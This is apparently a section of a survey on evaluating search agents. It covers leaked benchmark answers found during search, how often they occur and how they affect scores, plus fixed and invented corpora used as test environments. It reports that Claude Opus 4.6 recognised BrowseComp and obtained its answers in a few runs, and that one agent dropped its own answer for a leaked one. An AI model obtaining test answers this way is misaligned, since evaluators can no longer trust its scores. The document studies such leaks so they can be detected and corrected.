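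These worlds are much simpler than the web, with documents of about 18 words and a limit of eight tool calls. The wrong hypothesis came from a user, and an agent may treat its own guess differently. Xiao and Yu then told agents to look for opposing evidence or to read both sides. In some cases, agents opened more of the opposing evidence but became less accurate, so a tester can't assume that an agent that opens more of it will use it better.

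## Leaked answers, changing pages and the case for a fixed corpus

An agent can't easily answer questions about recent facts from memory, but it can still find the test's own answers online. The live web also changes between runs, so two agents given the same questions may still face different tests.

Suppose one agent finds Ada Renwick's birthplace in March and another fails to find it in June. The second agent may be worse at searching, or the site with her biography may have closed, or the search engine may have moved it from the first page of results to the fifth. If someone posts the question and its answer on a blog between the two tests, a weak agent could succeed in June where a better one failed in March.

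*UniACE* (2026) describes a version of BrowseComp that uses a local collection of pages, because sources on the web move or disappear and some of the original addresses had already expired. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes "fact drift", in which the right answer changes, and "difficulty collapse", in which someone publishes a page that answers a hard question directly. Yang and colleagues add that an outside company decides which pages a live search can reach, how to rank them and which extracts to show. They also point out that a popular test's questions leak over time through papers, leaderboards and published logs.

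### The first measurements of leaked answers

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the leak problem "search-time contamination". It occurs when an agent's search returns material from the test itself, such as a copy of the question with its answer.

The researchers ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Their software flagged a question if the agent retrieved a web address that was on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets, and contained the test's name. It flagged about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0–1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% on GPQA. In one logged case, an agent compared its own wrong answer with the leaked one and chose the leaked one.

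The agents did better on the flagged questions from Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but those questions could have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, so the leaked copies had helped.

They also limited searches to pages published before each test came out. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which could mean the agents had been using leaks on other sites. But the date filter also removes legitimate newer pages and works only where a page's date is known, so this result doesn't show how much of the fall came from leaks.

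The 3% figure may not apply to other agents. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset pages. But the software looked at only one site.

Test developers' usual precautions offer little protection. Some developers require people to register before downloading the questions, but anyone who registers can post a copy elsewhere. Others include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets AI developers find the test in their training data and remove it. But canary strings aren't designed to stop an agent from reading the page during a search, and Han and colleagues found copies of the test with the string removed.

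### Three levels of leakage in medical questions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face and separated leaks by how much they reveal.

| Level | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | A search result whose address points to the test or to an exam site | A list of address patterns |
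| Question text | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | The longest stretch of text shared with the question, divided by the question's length |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its answer | A language model judge |

The judge counted a page as a leak only if it contained long stretches of the question's exact wording and the correct answer. A similar question about a patient of a different age did not count.

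The study used six sets of medical and scientific questions, because revision sites, flashcard collections and forums widely copy exam questions. The agent was Tongyi DeepResearch, whose full trajectories can be inspected. The table combines all the questions for which the agent retrieved an explicit answer.

| Question set | Questions | Share with a leaked answer | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the full set |
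|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 88.9% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 97.1% | 91.3% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0% | 100% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 73.9% | 40.6% |

Accuracy after a leak was about 95% or higher on four of the six sets, although the 100% for HLE-149, a checked subset of Humanity's Last Exam, is based on only three questions. The true leak rates are probably somewhat higher than measured, because the judge missed about one leak in six, and raised no false alarms, on 160 Medbullets questions that people labelled by hand.

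The trajectories show the agent changing its provisional answer after it retrieved a leaked one. On MedMCQA, the provisional answer was right 19% of the time when the agent retrieved the leaked answer and 79% of the time one turn later. The rise is partly artificial, because the researchers counted turns without a provisional answer as wrong. Some pages also listed the multiple-choice options in a different order, which misled the agent until it had reasoned for another turn or two.

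Metadata leaks had no consistent effect. The agent did better on questions with such a leak on four sets and worse on the other two. The address patterns also included words as broad as "test" and "question", so a page about a blood test might have matched. A suspicious address alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent gained anything. Checking the page's contents is better, as is blocking the site and running the question again, as Han and colleagues did.

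The study reports a largest score inflation of 4%, on HLE-149. It doesn't explain the calculation, but the figure matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on the full set (24.8%) and on the 77 questions with no detected leak (20.8%). Those 77 questions may have been harder than the rest. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three questions, so failing all three without the leak would have lowered its score by just two points.

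### Why the overall effect stays small

A leak can almost guarantee a right answer and still barely change a test's total. Let λ be the share of questions with a leaked answer, a_L the agent's accuracy on them with the leak, and a_0 its accuracy on the same questions without it. The leak then raises the overall score by

λ(a_L − a_0)

On Humanity's Last Exam, λ was about 0.034. If Han and colleagues' 15% is a difference in percentage points, the leaks added about half a point to the score. On MedMCQA, λ was 0.243, but the agent was right on about 85% of the questions without a leaked answer. If it would have done equally well on the others without the leaks, the leaks added about 2.5 points.

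In an extreme case, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. Search raised its score only from 97% to 99%, because it could already answer nearly all of the questions.

Half a point can still change a ranking because the leading models' BrowseComp scores are so close. Leaks also matter more on hard tests, where a_0 is low and each leaked answer adds almost one full correct answer.

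An agent's leak rate depends on what it can search, and a specialised search engine avoids leaks only if the test questions come from sources it doesn't cover. On the same 100 MedQA questions, the rate was 9% for Step Deep Research and zero for Valyu, which seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. But when the researchers gave Valyu 100 questions derived from PubMed abstracts, it retrieved leaked answers for 65 or 78 of them (the study gives both figures).

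### Finding leaks on BrowseComp

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised the BrowseComp test and obtained its answers in a few runs. After improving its detection of such cases, the company flagged 11 questions in the multi-agent test and reran them with the leaked material blocked. The model still answered eight correctly, so its score fell by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

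A similar correction lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's multi-agent score by more, from 82.62% to 82.07%. Anthropic again flagged 11 questions, but this model answered only five of them correctly without the leaks. For each model's best single-agent result, the company simply marked the newly flagged answers as wrong. This may be slightly too harsh, since both models could answer some flagged questions without a leak.

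These corrections include only the cases that Anthropic detected, all of which its earlier checks had missed. On Humanity's Last Exam, the company blocks a list of sites and has a language model review every transcript. People then check only the transcripts that the model flags, so they don't look for leaks that the model missed in the others.

In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) offer a set of filters that other testers can add to their own scaffolds. The filters block known hosts of test data and any address that contains a test's name, and apply the same rules to search queries and results. When the researchers audited open-source agents, they found five forms of leak, including agents reading the published records of earlier agents' attempts. Such filters can miss a copy of a test on an unlisted site that doesn't name the test, though WebGPT's filter for shared wording could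 have caught it.

With these filters on, Pang and colleagues' own 9-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% on BrowseComp and 31.3% on LiveBrowseComp. This 30-point gap is similar to other models' gaps without the filters, so leaks that the filters can catch probably explain little of it.

### A frozen collection with labelled evidence

The most thorough way to keep an agent away from leaked answers and changing pages is to disconnect it from the web. BrowseComp-Plus, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, replaces the web with a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents and keeps 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Building it took four steps:

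1. OpenAI's o3 received each question with its answer and searched for pages that supported each clue. It failed to supply evidence for 124 questions.
2. Software downloaded the pages. The team dropped another 137 questions because at least one page would not download.
3. Fourteen university students checked that the documents supported every clue, and spent at least 20 minutes looking for anything missing. This took over 400 hours, and 830 of the remaining 1,005 questions passed.
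4. To collect hard negatives, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team downloaded up to 100 Google results for each.

The average question has about six supporting documents, of which about three contain the answer, and 76 negatives. The students' labels distinguish documents that support a clue from those that contain the answer, even implicitly. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has published, a web page listing seven papers contains the answer without stating the number.

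### Changing the search engine and the agent separately

On the live web, a tester sees the combined result of an agent and a search engine, but with a fixed corpus, the tester can change one while keeping the other the same. Chen, Ma and colleagues compared BM25, which matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which can match a query to a document with a similar meaning but different wording.

| Agent | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
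|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Search-R1, 32B | 0.5% | 3.9% | 10.4% |

The better search engine added 14 points to GPT-5's score and more than doubled Claude Opus 4's. GPT-5 also made slightly fewer searches, 21.7 per question instead of 23.2. The engine changed the agents' ranking too, as Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Opus 4 by 3.5 points with BM25 but lost by 7.5 points with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. If two laboratories test their agents with different search engines, the ranking may therefore depend on the engines.

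The labels also show where agents fail. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it received all the supporting documents, so most of its failures came from not finding them. On SealQA, it failed to answer about half of the questions correctly even with the supporting documents, so better searching would help it much less there.

Two agents can find the same amount of evidence and use it differently. With the better search engine, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B each retrieved about half of the supporting documents. Opus 4 cited 72% of those it retrieved and gpt-oss-120B cited 56%, but gpt-oss-120B answered more questions correctly. An accuracy score alone would not show the difference in citations, which matters to a reader who wants to check an answer.

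Part of the scaffold still affects the scores. The search tool returned five documents and showed only the first 512 tokens of each. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Models can still answer some questions from memory when the pages are frozen. GPT-5 and o3 answered 26% and 20% of the questions without search, and Chen, Ma and colleagues suggest that these models may have trained on BrowseComp. Pang and colleagues call this internal leakage, and they call it external leakage when an agent finds leaked answers during a search. A fixed corpus can exclude external leaks, but testers still need an agent's score without search to judge how much it remembered.

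### What the frozen collection loses

BrowseComp-Plus has only about 120 documents per question, all collected in searches for evidence or distractors for its questions, so an agent never has to search through the rest of the web. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google search, ten points lower than with the better search engine on the fixed corpus but four points higher than with BM25 on that corpus. A fixed-corpus score therefore predicts a live score poorly, and may be too high or too low depending on the search engine.

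The choice of questions may also make the test easier. Chen, Ma and colleagues removed more than a third of BrowseComp's questions because o3, their software or the students could not assemble the evidence. Some of those questions had probably lost their source pages, but others may have been the hardest to research. Because o3 proposed the first set of pages, the corpus may be biased towards evidence that o3 finds easily.

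Converting web pages to text also leaves out interactive pages and video, so the corpus can't test the kinds of searching that agents struggled with on MERRIN and Mind2Web 2. The students could not read all 100,195 documents for every question, so some documents that support an answer may be unlabeled.

Several researchers have tried to make the corpus more like the web. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) adds 900,000 educational web pages, bringing it to about a million. Most of these pages have nothing to do with the questions, so they should be easier to rule out than hard negatives. *CORE* (2026) uses a version that pairs the same questions with ClimbMix, a web collection of 400 billion tokens built for a different purpose. This avoids using a corpus collected around the test, but ClimbMix is still a single snapshot, so it can't show how an agent copes when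 a page changes or a search engine reorders its results.

### A world invented for the test

Chen, Shen and colleagues also invent the facts. Their test, MPW-Bench, has 1,608 questions about imagined future events, so an agent can't know the answers from training or find them on the real web.

A language model started with two real names from the same field, such as two phone brands, and wrote questions about their future. Another model broke each question into "atomic facts", the smallest pieces of information needed to answer it, made up a value for each, and worked out the answer. A question might ask which of two brands will sell more phones in Europe in 2031 after returns. The four facts would be each brand's sales and each brand's returns. Gemini 3 Pro then checked the facts for contradictions and tried to answer each question from them. These checks removed 392 of the 2,000 questions.

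When the agent searches, a third model plays the search engine and writes four short news items. What they contain depends on the query.

| Query | Search results |
|---|---|
| Asks for one fact that exists in the invented world | At least one item states the fact |
| Asks for one fact that doesn't exist there | Background only |
| Asks for several things at once, or for a comparison | Vague commentary with none of the facts |

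An agent therefore learns nothing useful by searching for the whole question at once. It has to split the question into parts and search for each one. The software records which facts each search reveals, so the researchers can measure coverage, the share of a question's facts that the agent found.

Agents were tested in three conditions. In the first, the agent received all the facts and could not search. In the second, it had to search but received advice on writing queries. In the third, it searched without advice.

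| Model | Correct with all facts supplied | Correct with search and advice | Correct with search alone | Coverage with search alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | n/a | n/a | 33.2% | 19.2% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 82.5% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 12.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4% | 19.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |

Qwen3-32B was the best model at combining facts but found few of them by searching, averaging 1.9 searches per question. Even GPT-5 stopped too soon on the hardest questions, which have at least 11 facts each. It averaged 9.9 searches on these, although a search reveals at most one fact and it could use up to 32 turns. Its queries also didn't improve during a run. In its longer runs, about 32% of first searches revealed a fact, and the running average then fell to 22–24%.

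GPT-5 must have answered some questions correctly without finding all the evidence. Its average coverage was 19.2%, so it found every fact for at most 19.2% of the questions, yet it answered 33.2% correctly. Many questions compare two names, so an agent could sometimes guess the right one, and it may not always have needed every fact.

The invented search engine is also stricter than a real one. Google may well return a useful page for a query that names two brands, but this engine never does. Tongyi DeepResearch's score more than doubled with advice on queries, so the 7.4% it scored without that advice partly reflects the engine's unusual rule. The search results never contradict the underlying facts, so the test doesn't show whether an agent can choose between conflicting sources. Because a language model writes the results during each run, two agents may read different text for the same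 query.

### Using the tests together

A fixed corpus is the best choice for comparing two agents or repeating an experiment a year later, but only tests on the live web can show how an agent copes with real search rankings, cluttered pages and changing content. A tester who wants to know how well an agent searches and why it fails could use both.

| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
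| Closed-book | How much the agent answers from memory | All searching |
| Fixed corpus, same search engine, different agents | Differences between agents | Ranking, clutter and change on the web |
| Fixed corpus, same agent, different search engines | How much the engine contributes | The same |
| Invented world | Planning searches and deciding when to stop, without help from memory | Judging real sources |
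| Live web, recent questions, leak filters | Performance of the whole system in real conditions | Why the system succeeded or failed |

The live test would need the most care. Testers could run the competing agents on the same day with the same search engine, then repeat the test a few weeks later. If every agent's score moved in the same direction, the web or the engine probably changed. If an agent's live score rose after an update but its fixed-corpus score did not, testers could look for leaks before crediting the update. Publishing the trajectories, as both Han and colleagues and Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend, would let other people look for leaks that the filters missed. But published trajectories can contain questions and answers, so testers would have to keep them away from the agents they test next.
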